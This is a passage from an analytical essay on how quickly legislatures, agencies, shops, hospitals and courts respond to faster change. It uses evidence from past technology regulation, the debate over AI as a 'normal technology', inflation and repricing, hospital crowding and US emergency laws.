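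The end dates also make the lags look shorter than they were, because these first responses were incomplete. The 1946 act kept nuclear energy a government monopoly, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress passed another act in 1954. The DNA guidelines applied to researchers who received federal money, and most companies were free to ignore them. The first federal safety standards for new cars took effect in 1968, and older cars without the new equipment stayed on the road for years.

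Faster change does not always bring faster responses, as the history of the car shows. The number of cars registered in the United States rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to about 8 million in 1920, a thousandfold increase in twenty years, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. A federal safety law came 46 years later, in 1966. States responded sooner with speed limits and driving licences, but regulating the design of the car itself took much longer.

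The idea that visible danger shortens lags fits nuclear weapons very well but explains little else. Cars were killing more than 10,000 Americans a year by 1920 and about 50,000 a year by 1966. Recombinant DNA had not injured anyone when biologists agreed to pause some of their own experiments. A danger that comes all at once may get more attention than one spread over thousands of separate crashes, which people could also blame on bad drivers.

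The number of parties probably explains more. The federal government owned the whole nuclear industry in 1945, and a fairly small group of biologists depended on one main funder. Car safety involved millions of drivers and some of the world's largest companies, which for decades didn't much want federal rules. Aviation fits this explanation less well, because it was a small industry and many of its leaders wanted regulation to reassure passengers and insurers, yet they still waited eight years for it after regular airmail began.

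Five cases are too few for any calculation to separate the three or more possible explanations. The cases also differ in the kind of response. A funding agency can issue guidelines without a vote in Congress, so the response in the DNA case may have been fast partly because it was modest.

### How long ordinary rules take

After a law passes, an agency usually has to write detailed rules. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The office attributed the delays to added procedural requirements, changing priorities and the demanding standard of evidence courts apply.

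For a planner writing a pacing rule, the range of completion times is more informative than the seven-year average. The same agency, under much the same statute, finished some standards fifteen times faster than others. Priorities seem to matter a lot, and they are the factor most likely to change if a technology suddenly becomes urgent. Legislatures, for example, have passed laws within days when they thought they had to.

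Many legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that accumulating procedures have steadily slowed it. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2010) found that extra procedures generally did not stop federal agencies from issuing rules promptly. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious slowdown at the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990. The workplace standards may therefore be unusually slow.

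### The case for carrying lags forward

The best argument that old lags will persist comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a guide they published a few months later. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is often the slowest because it requires many people to agree. Their example is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

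On this view, better AI doesn't remove the delays, because they lie outside the AI. A hospital's liability rules stay the same when a new model comes out. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that adoption happens "at human speed". He notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI by then, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The four stages are a much better reason to expect a long lag than Nardo's list of degree courses and election cycles, because they identify what has to happen before the lag can end.

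A long lag does not imply that anyone should slow AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities develop, since benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI. If institutions delay deployment, a capability can be far ahead of them and do little damage in the meantime. Nardo would count that as a dangerous gap. One can therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting a long lag and still reject the pacing rule that uses it.

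The argument is weaker for harms that need few users. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a model, but a criminal can try it the day it is released. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. Slow adoption by ordinary organisations doesn't protect against these harms, and may make things worse if those organisations are also slow to improve their defences.

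Critics have mostly disputed the assumption that the limits will stay outside AI's reach. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design can't overcome non-technical bottlenecks, though they concede in a footnote that self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong.

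Looking at what causes the delay could settle much of this disagreement. Capable AI could probably shorten an agency's seven-year process a lot if it takes that long because staff must read thousands of studies and draft replies to every comment, but AI may not help if the cause is disagreement between two political parties. Statutory waiting periods would stay the same until legislators changed the statute.

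People also disagree about whether AI needs to be deployed widely to improve. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption limits innovation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that each round of progress would then have to wait for people to deploy the previous one. It also describes the opposing view, that a system extremely good at programming might acquire general skills and then advance in other fields with little feedback from them. If that is right, capabilities could keep growing while adoption stayed slow.

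According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say their account of how people and AI will divide up work doesn't apply to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. Critics who expect AI to improve itself to that level are therefore worried about the case the account leaves out.

### How fast people are adopting AI

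The adoption figures support both sides because they measure different stages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI spread faster than the internet, reaching about 53% of people within three years of its general release. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts adoption at 62% of Americans in May 2026, based on self-reports. Bengio and colleagues write that use probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

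Firms are further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. This resembles the pattern for personal computers, which arrived almost everywhere at once but were used much more intensively in some places than in others.

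Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites ChatGPT's gain of 100 million users in its first two months as a clear example of fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to compare this with the growth of products such as Instagram, because Instagram was of little use until one's friends joined, while ChatGPT was useful to its first user, and curious people will try most new things once. They prefer to look at what people do with it. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

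These last figures are old by the standards of AI, and the first, which had looked like a sign of human inertia, partly reflected the product's design. People had to choose a model from a menu, and when OpenAI made the choice automatic in GPT-5, use of the reasoning models rose sharply. Awkward products may also have caused some past delays in adoption, but it is hard to know how many.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI adoption lacks one delay that slowed adoption of the internet. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers and connections to become affordable, and learned about the internet in the meantime. New AI capabilities reach users immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made adoption only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because people must keep deciding whether to use each new capability. Losing the delay may matter more for regulators, who could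 also use those years to prepare.

### Missing cases and slow technologies

All these records count only responses that eventually came. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and the seven-year average for workplace standards leaves out any that the agency abandoned. Suppose a government faces ten new problems. It passes laws that solve six of them after an average of eight years, but the other four are still unsolved after thirty. A historian who looks up the dates of the laws will report a lag of eight years. Including the four unsolved problems at their present age raises the average to almost 17 years, and it will keep rising until they are solved.

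This could even make an overloaded institution look fast. If problems arrive more quickly and the government deals only with the easy ones, the average lag among solved problems may fall while more and more problems go unsolved. To avoid this bias, a historian would need a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew which would lead to laws, and such lists are rare.

The effect of the pace of change is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Later technologies tended to arrive in richer countries with more engineers, better communications and larger governments, and any of these could shorten a lag regardless of the technology's speed. Nuclear energy arrived suddenly, but it also came at the end of a world war and threatened whole cities, so its one-year lag can't be attributed to speed alone.

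Finally, slow institutions may hold a technology back. Suppose inventors could release ten new machines a year, but firms won't buy a machine until an agency writes a rule for it, and the agency writes only one rule a year. Inventors will soon learn to release one machine a year. The record will then show one new machine and one new rule each year, and a planner might conclude that the agency can keep up with the natural pace of change. If a later kind of machine can be sold without a rule, inventors will release all ten, and nine more machines will go unregulated every year.

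## Organisations measured at more than one speed

Comparing cars with nuclear energy means comparing different decades and different kinds of response as well as different speeds. A better test would follow organisations of one kind doing the same job while conditions change slowly and then quickly. Nobody seems to have such a record for legislatures, but economists have an excellent one for shops changing their prices. Researchers have also compared hospital staff on quiet and busy days, appeal judges before and after a surge in cases, and drug reviewers near and far from a deadline.

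### How shops decide when to change a price

A shop's prices go out of date as its costs rise, so inflation is the pace of change. The gap is the difference between the shelf price and the most profitable price. The time between price changes isn't quite an adaptation lag, but it is much like one because it limits how long a price can stay wrong.

Economists explain the timing of price changes in two ways. In time-dependent models, the timing doesn't depend on how wrong the price is. A shop might reprice every January, or have the same one-in-ten chance of repricing every month. A shop with a fixed monthly chance behaves like the fixed-lag agency, which clears a constant share of its backlog. In state-dependent models, a shop shows a threshold response, repricing once its price is wrong enough to justify the trouble of changing it. Economists call this trouble a menu cost, after the expense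 of reprinting a restaurant's menus.

Argentina is a good place to compare these models because it went from hyperinflation to stable prices within a few years. *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices* (Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues, 2019) uses 8.6 million prices for 506 goods and services, which statisticians collected in Buenos Aires between December 1988 and September 1997. Inflation was almost 5,000% in 1989 and 1,500% in 1990, but a stabilisation plan in 1991 brought it down quickly, and prices later fell in some months. The table shows how long a price typically lasted at each level of inflation, first for standard goods such as bread and lettuce, then for more varied ones such as shoes and tourism.

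| Annual inflation | Standard goods | Varied goods |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6.3 months | 9.9 months |
| 10% to 100% | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 100% to 500% | 0.6 months | 0.8 months |
| Above 500% | 0.2 months | 0.3 months |

Low inflation had almost no effect on how often shops changed prices. When it rose from zero to 1% a year, shops changed prices only 0.04% more often, because they have many other reasons to change a price, such as a cheaper supplier or a new rival nearby. With no inflation, about half of all price changes are cuts. A little inflation means more increases and fewer cuts, so the total stays about the same.

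When inflation was high, the frequency of price changes rose steadily with inflation, but less than proportionally. Alvarez and colleagues estimated the elasticity, the percentage rise in frequency for each 1% rise in the inflation rate, at about one-half to two-thirds. Their simplest method gave 0.53. Their theory predicts a limit of two-thirds at very high inflation.

A short calculation shows where the two-thirds comes from. Suppose inflation is so high that a shop can ignore its other reasons for changing a price. Each change costs c, and a wrong price loses profit at a rate of B times the square of the gap. With inflation at π and a time T between changes, the price drifts by πT before the shop corrects it. The shop does best to start each new price a little too high, so that it spends half its life above the ideal and half below. The average squared gap is then (πT)²/12, and the shop's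 total cost per year is

c/T + B(πT)²/12.

This is lowest when T³ = 6c/(Bπ²), so the best time between changes shrinks as inflation to the power of two-thirds.

At the theoretical limit, if inflation becomes ten times as high, the shop changes its prices about 4.6 times as often. Each price lasts about 22% as long, but costs rise ten times as fast, so they still drift more than twice as far between changes. With the estimated elasticity of 0.53, the shop changes prices only 3.4 times as often, and the drift almost triples.

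Shops therefore fall between the simple agencies. If change were ten times as fast, a fixed lag would make the gap ten times as large, while a threshold response carried out without delay would leave the gap unchanged. When change is faster, real shops act sooner but also tolerate a larger gap, because constant repricing is expensive.

The larger gaps led customers to buy from the wrong shops. Shops selling the same thing changed their prices at different times, so at any moment some were much too cheap and others much too expensive. Alvarez and colleagues calculated that this alone reduces national output by about 1.5% when inflation is 100% a year and by about 8.5% when it is 500%. They estimated this by applying a formula to the spread of prices, and nobody observed the lost output directly.

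Differences between industries also shrank. With inflation below 10%, prices of standard goods lasted 14 months longer in a slow industry than in a fast one (comparing the 90th percentile with the 10th). With inflation above 500%, the difference was about 18 days. If institutions behave the same way, ranking regulators by their speed in calm years would do little to predict how far apart they would be under pressure.

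The theory assumes steady inflation, but Argentina's inflation was very unsteady. The results still changed little when the economists tried several measures of the inflation that shops expected. Shops in Israel, Norway, Poland and Mexico also changed prices about as often as Argentine shops did at the same rate of inflation, although Brazilian shops did so more often. The similarity across such different countries suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to Argentina.

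### What calm years conceal

Mexico's experience shows that price-setting under low inflation can be a misleading guide to price-setting under high inflation. Annual inflation was 6.8% in 1994, rose to 41.8% in 1995 after the peso collapsed, and fell to 3.9% by 2001. Gagnon (2009), in *Price Setting during Low and High Inflation*, found only a weak link between inflation and the frequency of price changes when inflation was below 10% to 15% a year.

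For goods whose prices the government didn't regulate, the share of prices that changed in a month was not linked to inflation in that range. Each extra percentage point of inflation raised the share of prices that shops increased by 0.31 points and lowered the share they cut by 0.32, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Above that range, shops were making few cuts, and each extra point of inflation raised the share of prices changing by about 0.4 points. Even with good data and correct statistics, an economist who had seen only the low-inflation years would have concluded that the timing of price changes does not depend on inflation.

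Mexican shops changed the prices of 24% of these goods in an average month of 1994 and 64% in April 1995. Inflation for the same goods had risen more than elevenfold, so the response was again much less than proportional, even allowing for repeat changes within a month, which the count leaves out. Gagnon also found that services responded less than goods. Many service prices changed in January and September regardless of inflation, so some parts of an economy apparently do adjust on a fixed schedule.

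April 1995 is a slightly unfair month to choose because the government also raised value added tax from 10% to 15% on 1 April. Shops passed on the increase within the month, almost entirely by changing more prices. They knew the exact size of the tax change and when it would take effect, which institutions rarely know about a new technology.

Argentine and Mexican shopkeepers had also lived through very high inflation in the 1980s, so they had practice. The energy shock of 2022 hit shops in countries with much less practice. Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2024), in *Large shocks travel fast*, collected daily prices from the websites of food retailers in the United States and several European countries. The frequency of price changes had varied little for years, then more than doubled in 2022 and 2023.

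They then asked whether records from before the shock could have predicted this, and found a useful clue in the size of past price changes. Shops that reprice at random times correct some prices that are barely wrong and others that are very wrong, so their changes vary a lot in size. Shops that wait until a price is far out of line rarely make tiny changes. Tiny changes were fairly rare before 2022, so the economists' model gave shops a strong tendency to act when a price was far out of line. The model predicted that a 10% jump in costs would multiply the frequency of price changes by about 1.5 and a 15% jump would double it. For jumps below about 5%, it behaved much like a time-dependent model.

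For legislatures, the equivalent evidence would be a record of how bad each problem was when a law passed. Similar levels of harm across laws would suggest that legislatures act once harm reaches a threshold. If the levels varied widely, that would suggest the timing depends on something else, such as the parliamentary calendar.

Cavallo and colleagues built their model after the shock, so the test is not a true forecast. The model also passes higher costs into prices faster than real shops did. And a single jump in costs differs from a lasting increase in the pace of change, because a shop that has caught up with a jump can go back to its old habits.

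A price is also much easier to change than a law. One manager can do it in an afternoon, without persuading anyone who would lose by it, and can reverse it the next day. The new price takes effect as soon as it is on the shelf, and it closes the whole gap, however many months of inflation have built up. A legislature has to find a majority, write something that courts will accept and then wait for an agency to enforce it, and a law on one kind of machine does nothing about the next kind. Shops are therefore probably close to the best case, and if even they let the gap double or triple when the pace rises tenfold, it would be optimistic to expect legislatures to do better.

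### Hospital staff who speed up, then tire

Thousands of shops can reprice on the same day because each uses its own staff. Patients in a hospital share beds and nurses, so hospitals are a better place to look for a capacity limit.

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied two jobs at one large American teaching hospital. The simpler job was moving patients between parts of the building. The researchers measured load as the share of transporters who were busy in a given hour and compared it with how long about 17,000 trips took, adjusting for the route, the equipment and the transporter. An average trip took 13 minutes. A 20% increase in load shortened trips by about 3%, which is less than half a minute.

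Even this small gain faded as the transporters slowed down after four hours of above-normal load. If load rises by ten percentage points from its average of 76%, trips speed up by about 2%, but four hours at that level slow them again by 0.9%. Tiredness therefore cancels a bit less than half of the gain within a single shift.

The other job was heart and chest surgery, for which Kc and Terwiesch used records of 2,740 patients from 2003 to 2006. The response was far larger here: when the number of patients in the unit was 10% higher, stays were about 20% shorter, or more than two days less than the average of 13. This response was more than proportional, unlike any in the price data.

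The 20% may not hold as a general rule. Doctors decide when a patient's stay ends, so a crowded unit can shorten stays by sending people home earlier, without anyone working faster. The 20% also applies only to a unit that has not been overworked beforehand. In a simpler estimate that leaves out overwork, a 10% increase in load shortens stays by only 5% or 6%. After load had run one percentage point above normal for a week, the next patients stayed about 2% longer. On these estimates, if load then stays one point above normal, the effect of overwork cancels most of the speeding up.

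Overwork was also associated with more deaths. After an unusually bad week, in which the unit was ten percentage points busier than normal, a patient's risk of dying in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher, an increase of about a third over the average risk of 6.8%. Load on its own had no clear effect on deaths. Early discharge seemed to raise the risk of death in the following month, but so few discharged patients died that it accounted for fewer than one extra death per thousand.

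Tiredness is one reason a busy hospital slows down, and congestion is another. In *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, Tucker and Berry Jaeker (2017) analyse two years of records from 203 hospitals in California and describe an N-shaped relation between occupancy and length of stay. As a hospital fills, stays first get longer, then shorter as staff hurry, then longer again once hurrying can no longer make up for the workload. A manager who had seen only the middle range of occupancy would think that a fuller hospital reliably has shorter stays.

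The surgical unit in the American study was usually about 78% full. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015) examine German hospitals closer to the limit. They argue that a department can absorb a rush of patients first by filling its empty beds, then by paying for overtime, hiring temporary staff and postponing planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder and give priority to the sickest. Until these measures are exhausted, the patients most at risk are fairly safe. Afterwards, staff cut corners even with seriously ill people, and stress leads them to make more mistakes.

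To test this, they followed 82,280 patients at 83 hospitals through the first week of their stay. The patients each had one of six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pneumonia. For each patient, they recorded the highest occupancy the department had reached so far during the stay. They allowed for differences between departments, for the season and for how ill the patients were. They also tried to correct for busy doctors' tendency to send healthier patients home, which leaves a sicker group behind and makes crowded wards look more dangerous than they are.

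They estimated that the danger begins at 92.5% occupancy. About 17% of the patients experienced higher occupancy than that, and crowding accounted for one in seven deaths among them. Across the whole sample, it accounted for 78 of the 4,247 deaths, or about one in 54. An analyst who looked only at the overall death rate could easily miss how severe the problem was for the patients exposed to crowding.

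The figure of 92.5% is approximate. Kuntz and colleagues had no reliable count of usable beds, so they treated the largest number of patients a department ever had at midnight as its capacity. Their method also fits a single bend to the curve, and would produce one even if the risk rose more gradually. But the raw figures show a similar pattern, with the death rate drifting down across the first nine tenths of the range of peak occupancy and then jumping in the last tenth.

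The limit can also differ considerably between organisations doing the same work. A University of Basel study that Niggli describes in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* found that smaller hospitals reach theirs much earlier. The queueing formula would suggest this, since busy and quiet days average out less in a small ward. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that nearby hospitals could have avoided about a third of the deaths from crowding by sharing their capacity. Calling in extra staff only when a ward was nearly full would have saved as many lives as a permanent increase, for 43% less money.

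COVID-19 strained intensive-care units more than ordinary busy weeks do. Dawn Bravata and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021, followed 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. For each patient in intensive care, they compared the number of COVID-19 patients in the unit with the unit's peak between March and August 2020. Patients treated when the unit was above three-quarters of its peak died at nearly twice the rate of those treated when it was below a quarter. The death rate was no higher between a quarter and a half of the peak, and the increase between a half and three-quarters was small and uncertain.

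This resembles the German pattern, with little harm across most of the range and a lot near the top. Crowding may not explain the whole difference, because the worst crowding often came early, when doctors knew less about the disease, and full units tend to admit only the sickest people. The statistical adjustments probably removed some of these effects, but perhaps not all.

### Judges and drug reviewers

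Courts and regulators are more like the institutions that respond to new technology than hospitals are. Two studies examined what happens to their decisions when they have less time for each one.

In 2002, the US Department of Justice changed its procedures so that the board hearing immigration appeals could clear its backlog much faster. Many of the people who lost then appealed to the federal courts. Most of these cases went to two of the regional appeal courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, whose caseloads rose by more than 40%. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Bert Huang, 2011) used this as a natural experiment and looked at civil appeals unrelated to immigration. In those two circuits, judges became less likely to overturn the lower court's decision, compared with judges elsewhere.

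Upholding a decision is usually less work than overturning it, since a judge who overturns has to explain what the lower court got wrong. The most likely explanation is therefore that busy judges looked less hard for mistakes. But nobody knows which of the civil decisions were wrong, so the study can't show how many errors the judges missed. Lawyers may also have changed which cases they appealed or settled once they knew the courts were overloaded.

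The case also shows that one institution can overload another by speeding up. When the immigration board shortened its delays, part of the work moved to the appeal courts. Measuring only the board's delays would have shown a clear improvement.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to hire reviewers and in return aims to decide on each application by a set date. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that these deadlines caused approvals to bunch in the last weeks before the due date. Drugs approved in the final two months had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times.

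These estimates are very imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The first could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 28. FDA officials wrote to the journal that the authors had recorded some drugs wrongly, and that the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting the errors. The authors replied that the pattern remained in the corrected data. Carpenter and a different group of colleagues found it again in a larger study in 2012, which makes recording errors a less likely explanation.

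Even if the pattern is real, haste may not be the whole cause. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline may be the doubtful ones, which would have caused more problems however long the FDA took. Comparing them with drugs approved just after a deadline helps, because those were presumably difficult too. But a reviewer may let a deadline pass because of a specific worry, then resolve it before approving the drug.

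FDA reviews became much faster in the decade after the 1992 law, but the agency also had many more reviewers, so the law's effect on speed is hard to separate from the effect of the money. The speedup is what one would expect from an institution that raises its capacity limit, and it is weak evidence of how fast the old staff could have worked.

### What these cases imply for slower institutions

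Speed responds to pressure, but the best evidence comes from shops and hospital staff. The studies of judges and drug reviewers measured what happened to decisions, and neither shows how much faster an unaided institution works when its workload grows. Shops responded only once inflation was fairly high, so an institution that seemed not to respond to faster change in the past may never have faced change that was fast enough.

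In most of these cases the response was also less than proportional. When inflation rose tenfold, Argentine shops changed prices roughly three to five times as often, and hospital transporters barely sped up when they were busier. Surgical patients' stays are the exception on the main estimate, but not on the simpler one. When the response is less than proportional, the gap still grows as the pace rises, but by less than it would with a fixed lag.

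The evidence for a limit on adaptation speed comes almost entirely from hospitals. Argentine shops kept changing their prices faster even when prices were nearly tripling in a month. Legislatures and regulators look more like hospitals, because many problems compete for the same committee time and few experts, but nobody in these studies measured their limit.

There is good evidence that quality falls when crowded wards speed up. A similar fall is plausible for courts and disputed for drug approvals. Lower quality tends to appear later than the gain in speed and in different records, as when a drug leaves the market years after its approval. Measuring speed alone would therefore make a hurried institution look better than it is.

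All of these organisations were also doing familiar work. A nurse on a crowded ward knows how to treat pneumonia, and a shopkeeper during hyperinflation knows to raise prices. Institutions facing a new technology must first work out the right response, and pressure may speed that up much less than it speeds up familiar work.

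## Emergency laws: how fast legislatures can act and what they leave out

In March 1933 the US Congress received a bill to rescue the country's banks and passed it the same day. If legislatures can act this quickly under pressure, the years they usually take may be a poor guide to how fast they would act if technology changed much faster. But that depends on what the quick laws left out, and on whether a legislature could keep passing them.

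### Why governments wait and then rush

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, attribute the long waits and sudden rushes to limited attention. Politicians receive far more information than they can use, so they watch one or two indicators and neglect the rest. Ideally, they would combine the indicators into something like an index, with a sensible weight for each, and adjust policy whenever the index moved. Because they don't, policy drifts away from what the neglected indicators would justify, and the error builds up until nobody can ignore it. For example, policymakers treated plentiful evidence of problems at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

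Procedure adds friction, because a bill's supporters have to win over committees, two chambers and a president. In the simplest version, the response is

R = bS − C,

where S is the strength of the signal, b converts it into a response, and C is the cost of reaching agreement. If b is 1 and C is 5, a problem of size 4 gets no response and a problem of size 6 gets a response of 1. Jones and Baumgartner think the cost also varies with the signal. Opponents may block a modest change but join in when the problem looks serious enough. If a problem of size 10 wins them over, the cost disappears and the response leaps to 10. This is a threshold response, like that of the agency that waits for its backlog to build up, except that here the threshold comes from politics.

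The theory predicts that if governments weighed many independent indicators fairly evenly, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this by adding up five oddly distributed random indicators 10,000 times. With equal weights, the totals were close to a bell curve. When one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the simulation produced far more tiny and huge totals and fewer middling ones. Changes in US federal programmes between 1947 and 2003 resemble the unequal-weight results. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year after inflation, but some more than doubled in a single year.

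In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven Western democracies by comparing yearly percentage changes in each spending category. They found it under both presidents and prime ministers, and in both local and national government. In most countries increases were more extreme than cuts, and local budgets jumped less than national ones. They called the pattern a law because the large changes seemed to follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same factor.

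The evidence that spending changes have long tails is stronger than the evidence that they follow a power law. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, retested 204 yearly changes in US federal spending and could not rule out a power law, but two other long-tailed curves fitted about equally well. Only 48 to 69 of the changes, depending on the type of spending, were large enough to help decide between the curves. Political scientists also disagree about how to measure the tails, as Workman and Thomas (2024) describe.

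Long tails don't prove that governments misjudge problems, either. The simulated indicators moved independently, but a war or a pandemic moves many real indicators at once, so even a government that weighed everything sensibly would make some enormous changes. The studies also measure how much governments change their spending, not how quickly, and a large change can still come late.

Even so, an average from quiet years is clearly a bad forecast. Suppose a government raises spending on some problem by 2% a year for nineteen years and by 80% in the twentieth, then repeats the cycle. The true average is 5.9% a year, but half of all ten-year records miss the jump and average 2%, and the other half include it and average 9.8%. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) found a similar pattern in US spending from 1791 to 2010, with three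 periods of steady exponential growth separated by breaks that coincided with wars or economic collapse.

### Four laws in a hurry

The table gives the time from trigger to signature for four American emergency laws. As with the older laws on cars and aviation, the lag depends heavily on which event is chosen as the trigger.

| Act | Usual start | Signature | Days | Another start | Days from there |
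|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act | National bank closure, 6 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 3 | Michigan's bank closure, 14 February 1933 | 23 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Oklahoma City bombing, 19 April 1995 | 2,382 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | Rescue of the bank Bear Stearns, 16 March 2008 | 201 |
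| CARES Act | National emergency over COVID-19, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 | First confirmed US case, 21 January 2020 | 66 |

When Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, every state had already closed its banks or restricted payments. He closed banks nationwide at 1 a.m. on 6 March. Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933* traces his proclamation to drafts that officials had prepared for his predecessor, Herbert Hoover. Accounts differ on the origins of the bill that followed. Greene, in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, credits Treasury staff under Hoover, while HeinOnline describes three days of furious writing after the inauguration. Both may be partly right, since Financial History (2023) reports that Hoover's Treasury secretary and his team stayed on to help the new administration.

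Many members of Congress had no chance to read the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 before they voted on it, but it worked well. Sound banks began reopening four days later, and by the end of March the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash withdrawn in the weeks before the closure. The Act also declared Roosevelt's closure of the banks legal after the fact and gave presidents wide peacetime powers over gold and foreign exchange. Congress didn't confine those powers to wartime until 1977, when it passed a separate law for peacetime emergencies.

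The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, took longest, although parts of it had been proposed years earlier. In May 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed allowing emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases and defining domestic terrorism. The Senate set his proposal aside, a move Senator John Ashcroft supported. On 19 September 2001 Ashcroft, by then attorney general, brought the administration's draft to Congress, and the final Act contained a definition of domestic terrorism very similar to Lieberman's.

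In a speech in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, described the shortcuts Congress took to pass the bill. Senate leaders bypassed his committee, so its members never went through the text and amended it. Attorney General John Ashcroft appeared before them for an hour and three-quarters, too little time for everyone to ask a question, and he had not answered their written questions by the time they voted. The House and Senate settled their differences informally, without the usual conference. Leahy expected some provisions to face difficult tests in court, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not authorise the government's bulk collection of phone records.

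Treasury staff had already outlined a rescue in April 2008, in a memo called "Break the Glass" that proposed buying mortgage assets from banks and listed buying shares in the banks as an alternative. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's draft bill, which became public on 20 September, asked for $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing his purchases. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, recount what followed. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. The Senate passed another version two days later, with a large package of mostly unrelated tax breaks to attract votes.

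The final Act added audits and allowed limited judicial review, but let the Treasury buy a wider range of assets than Paulson had asked for. Eleven days after the signing, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks. In November, less than six weeks after the signing, it dropped the planned mortgage purchases, which had been the subject of most of the debate in Congress. In 2010 Congress cut the ceiling to $475 billion, and the power to make new commitments expired that October.

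The CARES Act's drafters could copy from earlier rescues, which had included payments to households, loan guarantees and support for Federal Reserve lending, although nobody had a complete draft before the pandemic. The Senate passed the bill 96–0 without a committee hearing or amendment session. The House approved it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted on about $2.2 trillion of spending and loans. Money for small-business loans ran out thirteen days after the programme opened. Congress added more in April and loosened the terms in June. A dispute over whether Alaska Native corporations could share in the money for tribal governments reached the Supreme Court, which ruled for the corporations in 2021.

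### After the signature

Some of these laws worked almost as quickly as Congress passed them. Within four weeks of the 2008 Act, the Treasury had put $115 billion into eight large banks. Rules that thousands of firms must follow take much longer. Even paying people can be slow, and many had long waits for unemployment benefits under the CARES Act.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, became law in July 2010, thirteen months after the Treasury published its proposals. That was slower than the emergency laws but fairly quick for a statute of more than 800 pages. The act called for nearly 400 rules, and after five years the agencies had finished about two-thirds of them. They completed the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, in December 2013. A rule requiring listed companies to recover bonuses paid on the basis of faulty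 accounts took until October 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote its rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments three times, because a court threw out the first version and Congress threw out the second.

Congress's response to Lehman's collapse therefore took less than two years measured to the signing of the law, but about fourteen measured to the bonus rule. This fits Friedman's suspicion that a quicker decision can mean a longer wait for results, but the type of task probably matters more. The Treasury could buy shares from eight banks once they agreed, while a rule for every listed company gives thousands of firms a reason to object, and some of them will sue.

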